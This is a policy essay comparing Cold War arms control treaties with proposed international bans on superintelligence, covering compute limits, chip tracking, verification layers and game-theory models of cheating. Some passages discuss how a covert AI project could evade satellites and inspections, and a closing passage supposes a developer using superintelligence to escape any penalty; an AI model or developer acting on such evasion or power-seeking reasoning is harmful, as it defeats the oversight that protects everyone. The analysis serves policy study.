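In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% have no oversight. The lack of inspectors in the Biological Weapons Convention is therefore not unusual, but a list of agreements can't show why other negotiations failed.

Timing matters. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and conclude that such agreements need mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. But an analysis in War on the Rocks found that states have reached arms control agreements in both tense and calm periods. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that changes within a country, such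 as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible. Comparing two bans from the same year cannot test any of these ideas, because the leaders and tensions were the same for both.

### Why governments kept gas

Gas had mixed results in battle. At Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let 170 tons of chlorine drift towards the French lines. The gas killed or injured 6,000 troops and the rest fled, but the German infantry was reluctant to advance into the cloud. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) concludes that gas had little effect on the outcome of the war.

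In the Second World War the main powers each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used it in battle. Scharre and Lamberth say this was because commanders knew by then that gas would not decide a campaign, and because they feared retaliation in kind. Japan did use gas against China, which had none of its own.

By 1972 the history of gas warfare could support either giving up gas or keeping it. Gas had not won a war, so states might safely give it up. But governments that thought their own stocks had deterred an enemy from using gas had a reason to keep them, since answering a gas attack with a nuclear weapon would start a much worse war. Gas also had a use on the battlefield that germs lacked. The threat alone forces enemy soldiers into masks, which make it harder for them to breathe, see and shoot, while germs take days to make anyone ill.

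The obstacles shrank. Soviet negotiators had argued that inspections of chemical sites should be voluntary, but from about the mid-1980s they moved towards accepting compulsory ones. The American government had doubts about inspections too. In 1984 the Pentagon wanted to propose unimpeded access to all military and government-owned sites, but the State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States could not accept such access itself.

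The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to destroy their stocks and accept inspections. By 2022 inspectors had verified the destruction of 99% of declared stocks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts it as one of only two major agreements outside the nuclear field since 1945 that require verification. The end of the Cold War had probably also made chemical weapons less valuable to the two largest owners. The inspections and this loss of value came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

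### A substitute in the model of two rivals

In the earlier model, a test in the air gives a state 10 units of security, takes 10 from its rival and does 1 unit of harm to every country through fallout. Suppose that underground tests give a state 8 units, take 8 from its rival and spread no fallout. If both rivals keep a ban on tests in the air, each tests underground, gaining 8 and losing 8, so keeping the ban is still worth 0.

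A state that secretly tests in the air gets the full 10 but loses 8 to its rival's underground tests and 1 to fallout. It ends up with 1, compared with 9 in the model without underground testing. If the rival finds out, both go back to testing in the air and each ends up with −2. With a chance of detection *p*, the cheat's expected payoff is 1(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 1 − 3*p*. Cheating no longer brings a gain once *p* reaches one third, compared with about 82% in the model without underground testing.

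If the substitute supplies *s* units, the threshold is (9 − *s*)/(11 − *s*). A substitute worth 5 units lowers it only to two thirds, while one worth 9 removes the temptation, because the remaining unit of security only makes up for the fallout. A bystander country still gains as much from the ban as it did before. The substitute does not slow the arms race, which causes no net loss in the model because the rivals' gains cancel out.

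The Partial Test Ban Treaty may not have needed the substitute to deter cheating, because American instruments could already identify all but the smallest tests in the air reliably enough to meet even the higher threshold. The substitute mattered more for getting the treaty accepted, since the Joint Chiefs' support depended on it.

A substitute can also make a ban harder to accept if it benefits one side more than the other. If American underground tests are worth 8 and Soviet ones only 4, the Soviet Union would gain 4 from its own tests under the ban and lose 8 from American ones, for a total of −4. It would refuse, because it would get −2 without a ban. This is consistent with Nikita Khrushchev's refusals up to 1962, when the United States had far more experience of testing underground. China, which could not yet test underground, would have done even worse under the ban.

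American officials saw nuclear weapons as a substitute for germ weapons. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and built germ weapons despite having signed the convention. The Soviet Union is harder to explain this way, because it had a huge nuclear arsenal and still violated the convention. But the scientists who promoted its germ weapons programme wanted laboratories and modern genetics, which nuclear weapons could not give them.

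### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals would have good reason to limit their weapons and save the money if monitoring could reliably catch cheats, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors may also learn how to attack a base or how weak the army is, and not because states fear cheating, since a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

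In their model, one state can arm in secret while another watches. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, the watcher still catches it with probability τ. Arming costs *k*, and *G* is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapon than it would be if caught. *S* is what the two states together save by having a deal. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, a deal is possible if

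[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the watcher catches it or because the new weapon appears, multiplied by the most the cheat could lose when the deal ends. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain by arming. Suppose *S* = 2, *G* = 6 and *k* = 0.2. If arming has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watcher has to catch about 11% of the unsuccessful attempts, but if the chance is 30%, it has to catch about 71%. A weapon that a state can make quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

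When national means are good enough to catch cheating, the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an open deal, with inspectors. They can agree to one only if the inspectors can see enough to catch cheating without learning so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Countries could agree to the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 because battleships take years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. Talks between the wars on limiting aircraft and armies failed partly because Britain refused inspections. The head of its navy ministry feared that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning Britain's military weakness. Khrushchev had much the same fear about inspectors in the Soviet Union.

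This theory explains the 1963 treaty well. Fallout allowed a closed deal on tests in the air, while a ban on underground tests would have required an open deal, which Khrushchev thought unsafe. The theory fits the Biological Weapons Convention less well. National means could detect very few violations, so a closed deal should have been possible only if almost nobody was tempted to cheat. The theory explains why the convention has no inspectors and why the Soviet Union broke it, but not why the United States signed a treaty it could not check. The United States signed because it had already given up the weapons and had little more to lose.

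How much monitoring is enough is also a political choice. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number in the dispute over three or seven inspections a year came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept. The American government later made the same kind of judgement when it accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections.

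### Technologies that are hard to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) asked which technologies make inspections hardest. They sorted 24 kinds of weapon technology by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. When a technology is widely used, an inspector who checks one weapon is likely to learn about many other things.

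| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles | Warships: states rely mostly on national means |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear fuel plants: intrusive inspections can work | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: a "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe found only one arms control agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, and they say its serious verification problems support their theory. This is a little too convenient, because a missing treaty and an unverified one would then both count as evidence. More accurately, the technology explains why the convention has no inspectors, while the low value that American officials put on the weapons helps explain why it exists.

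Chemical technology is just as common in civilian industry, but only specialised military units handle chemical weapons, so an inspector learns little about the rest of the army. This helps explain why states accepted inspections of chemical plants, although companies won limits to protect their trade secrets. By this reasoning, however, the chemical treaty should have come first.

The scheme has to be extended to cover a test ban, because Vaynman and Volpe classify weapons and the plants that make them, not explosions. Nuclear technology has few uses, so inspections should be fairly safe, and many countries accepted inspections of their nuclear plants under a 1968 treaty. But inspectors looking for a hidden test would have gone wherever the ground had shaken. The Soviet government worried about what they would see around the site and on the way there, which had little to do with nuclear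 technology.

### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth ask more broadly whether states want a ban and whether they could make it work, which they call desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and danger to political stability. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply with it, whether they can check on one another, and how many of them have to agree.

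The partial test ban was feasible because its rule was clear, fallout exposed violations, and three governments were enough to start it. It was also desirable because fallout alarmed people and underground tests preserved most of the military value of testing. A comprehensive ban had an even simpler rule, but it was harder to check and would have sacrificed more of that military value. Biological weapons seemed horrible and not very useful, so a ban on them could be agreed despite poor verification. Chemical weapons also seemed horrible, but they seemed more useful, which made a ban harder to agree.

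This account fits all four cases, but that is partly because it is so flexible. Neither value nor horribleness has a scale, so anyone who knows the outcome can adjust their ratings of both to fit. Scharre and Lamberth class both treaties as generally successful with some exceptions. For the Biological Weapons Convention, the exception was a Soviet programme with dozens of facilities.

### Do states ban only what they do not want?

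Sceptics have a simpler explanation, that states agree to ban weapons they do not consider critical to their goals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they do consider critical. It cites the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book on the subject is subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. Even Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, agree that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

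The objection has a lot of truth in it, but it assumes everyone already knew how useful the weapons would be. Nixon's science advisers called germ weapons unreliable, while biologists in Moscow persuaded the Communist Party that genetics would make them much more useful. The two governments, both with enormous nuclear arsenals, reached these opposite conclusions within about two years.

Opinions about nuclear tests changed even faster. The Joint Chiefs insisted on atmospheric tests in April 1963 but supported the ban in August, although the tests were still as informative as they had been in April.

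Experts contributed to many of these changes. Eoin McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how networks of scientists, officials and people from industry shaped nuclear arms control. But experts also argued for weapons, as Edward Teller did in Washington and Yuri Ovchinnikov in Moscow. Experts seem to have had most influence when officials already leaned towards their view, as Nixon's did towards Matthew Meselson's view of germ weapons, and no scientist persuaded either superpower to give up nuclear weapons.

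The objection also risks being circular. If the only evidence that a weapon was useless is that states banned it, no case could count against the theory. A fair test has to use what governments thought before the negotiations. By that standard, tests in the air are a counterexample, and so are the medium-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union banned in 1987 after spending heavily to deploy them. In both cases, though, the two sides kept something similar, since they could still test underground and launch missiles from aircraft and ships.

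The objection is therefore stronger if it claims only that states rarely give up something they value unless they can keep most of its benefits in another way. The chemical treaty is the hardest case for this claim, because gas could still do things on a battlefield that other weapons could not, yet its owners agreed to destroy all of it. By 1993, however, the two largest owners no longer expected to fight each other in Europe.

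## Proposed treaties on dangerous AI development and how they would be checked

A ban on superintelligence would require governments to give up something many of them value highly, so its designers try to preserve most of the benefits AI already brings. The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They want the ban to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades, and admit that the political will for it does not exist yet.

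### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft mainly limits *compute*, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its answers. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

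Under the draft, nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. For training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller projects need no permission. People may keep using existing models, but may not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The top limit was strict even in 2025, when between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded it.

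Other proposals set very different limits, because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" with a ceiling of 10²⁵. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, two of which allow 10²⁷, a thousand times the draft's limit.

The rules on chips would make these limits enforceable. Each member would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

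Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. This looks feasible because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Taiwan's diplomatic status complicates inspections there, but Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the treaty behind them. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

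Inspectors at the declared sites would check that the chips were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can restrict a site to permitted work. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

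Limits on training would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. The draft therefore restricts research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop progress.

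Checking what people are studying is harder than counting chips. The draft relies on interviews, employment records and auditors inside certain organisations. Inspectors might also find an unapproved method in a medium-sized training run, a sign that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, starting with ways to find secret projects.

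The estimate of 5,000 includes only humans. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so inspectors would also have to check what permitted models were working on. Scher and colleagues expected this to be much harder than checking whether anyone was training a new model.

### Who decides, and what happens to countries that stay out

An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty. A technical body under it would employ specialists and could change the limits quickly, but either member could veto a change. If a member suspected a secret site, the council could call an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, about the number the United States first wanted under a nuclear test ban in 1960.

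The weakness is that the whole council must approve an inspection, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block an investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to rely on their own intelligence agencies too, and the technical body would have to give both everything it learned. Either power might learn from these sources that the other was hiding something, but inspectors still could not enter the site without the council's approval.

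Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, which would give them a reason to join. If a state or company anywhere tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still become a target.

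Neither Cold War treaty authorised force against holdouts. Scher and colleagues propose allowing it because they think a single superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, so the ban would have to cover every country. The threat of force would deter a small country more than a nuclear power, which could retaliate whatever the other members had promised.

Scher and colleagues often cite earlier treaties, but they warn that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to a measure, not that the measure will work. They use the Partial Test Ban Treaty as an example of starting with a ban on what states can check, and suggest that an AI treaty could likewise start with the largest clusters. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for regular conferences that strengthen a treaty through non-binding measures. They take their short-notice inspections and withdrawal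 clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the clause's wording goes back to the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

Earlier treaties are less helpful on how to end a ban. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed several, including the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none that specifies when it has served its purpose. Finke recommends a ban of fixed length, after which a new organisation would set conditions for resuming development. Finke also prefers four months' notice of withdrawal to the draft's twelve, because a country outside the treaty could build a large data centre in about four months and members might need to respond.

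### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Each state needs to know that its rival has described its declared projects accurately and has no undeclared ones. The paper proposes six largely independent sources of evidence, called layers.

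| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; states may distrust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Inspectors estimate a site's total computing and compare it with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
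| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers reveal violations | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. The three that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. The three technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until engineers make substantial progress.

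The value of having six layers depends on how independent they are. If each has a 30% chance of exposing a violation and all six work independently, at least one will succeed about 88% of the time. But nobody installs taps or sensors at a secret site, and built-in features help only if the chips there have them. At least one of the three layers that rely on people would succeed about 66% of the time if they were independent, but a government that frightens its staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, as the KGB did at Biopreparat. If such secrecy meant that all three always failed together, the chance would fall to 30%.

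### Which hardware checks are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to use. Several work today, including physical inspections, export controls and the billing records of companies that rent out computing power. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power and network use with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to mislead it.

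Chip registries and location checks could follow fairly soon. To check a location, a trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. A few dozen servers could cover the world, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years.

The checks that a treaty needs most are the least developed. A tamper-resistant meter that counted each chip's operations would be the most direct way to enforce a training limit, but no working prototype exists. Developers also cannot yet use cryptography to prove how they trained a large model without revealing their secrets. The idea that several governments would each hold a key to every large training run is still speculative.

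Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they had started in April 2026, when Ansari wrote, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could refit existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, a treaty would rely on inspectors on site.

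Ansari argues that the hardware only has to show when somebody has tampered with it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. It doesn't have to be impossible to break into. A government could defeat the protection on a few chips in a specialised laboratory, but doing so to thousands would be very expensive. Ansari is more worried about a flaw that a state plants at the factory, because every chip from that production run would have it.

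### How a secret project might come to light

The hardest case is a covert violator with an AI counterpart of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Sales records are a good place to start, as they were in Iraq. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think analysts could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But Epoch AI had located only 15% of the chips, since knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

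This gap should shrink if inspectors track all new chips. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a government with a hidden stock could not easily replace it.

A data centre also uses a lot of electricity and must remove the heat. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts day and night, and their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test of satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones in the sample. Electricity records are less distinctive, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock.

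The table combines the estimates of detectability with calculations by Scher and colleagues, who assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed.

| Cluster, in H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Chance of detection if nobody conceals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 hours | Very high |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 28 hours | High |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | Uncertain |
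| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 4 months | Low |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 2 years | Very low |

The figure of 10,000 chips is based on one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government were hiding one, searchers could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

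Satellites therefore cannot enforce the draft's rule, which covers clusters about 600 times smaller than those satellites reliably find. A thousand hidden chips would pass the training limit in 12 days and could perform about 31 times the limit in a year. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, so a small violation would not necessarily be disastrous, but nobody knows whether the margin is wide enough.

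A secret AI project might also be detected through its spending and staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that such a project would be very expensive and might leave a trail of purchases. It would also need some of the hundreds to thousands of people who can build frontier systems or the chips for them, and other governments could check whether known experts were still in their declared jobs.

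The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel any contract that forbade them to speak. Staff who thought an AI project might kill their families would have a strong reason to come forward. But an important defector exposed the Soviet bioweapons programme only about 18 years after its great expansion, and an AI project could do its damage much sooner.

### Why the checks would weaken over time

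Better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, 120 in four and 14 in six. Fourteen is below the number the draft allows anyone to own without supervision. More efficient chips would make the project's site even smaller.

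Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors could adjust to a steady decline by lowering the limits every year, but they might have no warning of a jump.

Training across distant sites is another problem for inspectors. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on computers on different continents. These models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to the largest projects. If it can, inspectors will no longer be able to assume that a large project occupies one big building.

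Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do. Inspectors at a declared site can watch every chip, however little computing a violation takes, and chip factories will stay large and few for some years. Finding hidden sites will stay about as hard as it is now if the research ban holds, but successful secret research would also make a secret project easier to hide.

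### What governments have agreed so far

No government has accepted anything like the draft. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

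On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN secretary-general asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

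The United States and China, which would lead the draft's coalition, have begun to talk about AI. After a September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, although Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. They also planned to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

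Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their treaty that starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders and secure lines of communication. The steps taken in 2026 resemble that beginning. Neither government has announced either of the next two steps, which are confidential reports on data centres and advance notice of large training runs.

### The case against a ban

Opponents say a ban would sacrifice enormous benefits. Baker and colleagues quote a senior American legislator who warned that with overly aggressive regulation "we'll wind up ceding ground to China", and participants in China's policy debate who argued that failing to develop "is the greatest threat to security". Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful abilities and America's lead, but reply that it would also bind China and that everyone could keep using existing systems.

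Whether the benefits outweigh the danger depends on how large the danger is. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. A 20-year ban that removed this risk completely would cause as many deaths as it prevented only if, by delaying medical progress, it stopped AI from saving 40 million people a year, about two thirds of everyone who dies. At a risk of 1%, the figure is four million a year, which better medicine could plausibly save. This calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for a ban. It also leaves out the chance that the ban fails, which would weaken the case.

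Another objection is that a ban would concentrate power. Some researchers who favour controls on compute warn that intrusive measures "risk infringing on civil liberties", and others fear that oppressive governments could misuse chip registries, according to Ansari. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology. That reply applies only if somebody can control a superintelligence, and they doubt that anyone currently knows how.

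The draft would also give the United States and China more power than other members. The two could amend the treaty by themselves, and their amendments would bind everyone else. Countries without large AI companies could object, as France did to the test ban, that the treaty protects the leaders' advantage. Scher and colleagues would allow other states onto the council, but only by negotiation.

The key terms are also hard to define. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so in practice the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. It also defines AI so broadly that Scher and colleagues want to narrow the definition to exclude spellcheckers. Public usage is even looser. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi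 agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

A numerical limit is clearer, but it may be based on the wrong measure. The researcher Sara Hooker calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as Ansari reports, because a developer can make a model more capable after training it. The internet-policy scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. That objection is weaker while frontier training needs large numbers of specialized chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the limits, but this works only if the experts keep up with the field.

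One objection to a ban is that it would restrain honest countries and reward those that cheat. Scher and colleagues answer that racing to build superintelligence would be disastrous for the winner too, so cheating would bring no real advantage. That is persuasive to a government that expects to lose control of whatever it builds. But a government could fear superintelligence and still believe that a system slightly above the limit would be safe and give it an edge. Fear of superintelligence might therefore lead both sides to agree on a lower limit without removing the temptation to go slightly over it.

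The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued before the September talks that slowing AI development would require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. Self-interest can lead both governments to join a treaty, but each would still want to know whether the other was cheating. A government that believed the other's secret project was close to success would have to choose whether to attack the project, keep to the treaty anyway, or start its own.

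## What the two treaties imply for AI developers who accept risks to everyone

How a developer responds to a ban depends partly on how it sees the danger it creates. A *reckless actor* gives little or no weight to the chance that its activity harms everyone, itself included. A developer could be reckless because it mistakenly thinks the risk is small, because it sees the risk and gambles on it for the possible reward, or because it is indifferent to whether anyone survives.

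### Mistaken, gambling and indifferent actors

The nearest historical match for an AI developer that is mistaken about the risks it imposes is the Atomic Energy Commission, which maintained in the 1950s that fallout harmed nobody. France similarly told the Australian government that the fallout reaching Australia was negligible. But the commission's own studies were raising questions about strontium-90, so it is hard to say how much of its confidence was honest error. An organisation whose budget depends on an activity has reasons not to look closely at the dangers.

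Nobody in the history of either treaty knowingly gambled with human extinction. President John F. Kennedy disliked adding to the fallout but authorised atmospheric tests in 1962 because the Soviet Union had resumed its own. The harm he accepted was nearly certain but very small for each person. Soviet leaders ran a risk more like the one people fear from AI, a small chance of an enormous harm. They knew that germs could escape from their institutes but still let the military make smallpox weapons. No public record shows whether they weighed the danger, so some of them may have misjudged it rather than knowingly accepted it. Smallpox killed only about 30% of the people it infected, so even the worst escape would have left most of humanity alive.

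No government in these cases was indifferent to its own survival. A private group, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, came closest. It sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and released nerve gas in the city's subway in 1995, but even its leader taught that believers would survive the world war he predicted. The Biological Weapons Convention deals with such groups only indirectly, by requiring governments to outlaw the weapons in their own countries.

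The leading AI companies look more like gamblers. Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. Benton was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Still, the companies do not behave as if they were indifferent, since both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing one kind of training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

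Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's position in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that a company can raise standards throughout the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this "race to the top" works much better if the company is at the frontier. The critic Nathan Calvin had complained that Anthropic abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility and pointed to sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying a model.

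President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, but this was easy because his officials thought the weapons had little use. A company that stopped developing AI while its rivals continued would give up the product it exists to sell. Its willingness to accept a ban that also binds its rivals is a better test of its motives. A company that is racing only because it believes others would do worse should welcome such a ban, while one that wants the gains for itself will look for reasons to refuse.

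### The model with an actor that ignores the harm

In the earlier model of two rivals, a test is worth 10 to the tester, costs the rival 10 and does 1 unit of harm to every country. An indifferent actor counts the harm as zero. It gets 10 if it tests while its rival abstains, 0 if both test and 0 if both keep the ban. Suppose that getting caught leads only to a return to mutual testing. With a chance of detection *p*, cheating has an expected value of

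10(1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 10(1 − *p*)

This is above zero unless *p* is exactly 1, so an indifferent actor would still gain slightly by cheating even if inspectors caught 99% of violations. A government that counts the harm stops cheating once inspectors catch about 82%, because it loses 2 from fallout if both sides resume testing, while the indifferent actor loses nothing.

A penalty can deter it, provided that it cares about something the penalty takes away, such as money or power. If a cheat who is caught also loses 40, the expected value becomes

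10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*

which falls to zero at *p* = 10/50. A 20% chance of detection is then enough.

The same steps work for any prize *g*, any harm *h* as the actor counts it, and any penalty *F*. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches (*g* − *h*)/(*g* + *h* + *F*). In the table, the true harm is 5, but only the cautious actor and the gambler count it correctly.

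| Actor | Prize | Harm as the actor counts it | Detection needed with no penalty | Detection needed with a penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 5 | 33% | 9% |
| Mistaken | 10 | 1 | 82% | 18% |
| Indifferent | 10 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| Gambling | 100 | 5 | 90% | 66% |

A penalty deters the indifferent actor almost as easily as the mistaken one. The gambler is much harder to deter, even though it counts the harm in full, because its prize is ten times as large. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be 370. The size of the prize could therefore be a bigger problem for treaty designers than a developer's lack of concern for others.

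The calculation assumes that the penalty comes in time, but if a hidden project kills everyone, nobody will be left to impose one. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of finding such a project in any year, but the project takes only three months. The chance of catching it before it finishes is about 5%, so cheating is worth about 7 despite the penalty of 40. Deterring it would require a penalty of about 174.

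A developer may also expect superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage over every government, so that no court or coalition could punish it afterwards. A developer that is 90% sure of this would count a penalty of 40 as only 4, and deterring it would take a 71% chance of detection. The Soviet Union could not have expected such an advantage from germ weapons, since the United States would still have had its nuclear arsenal.

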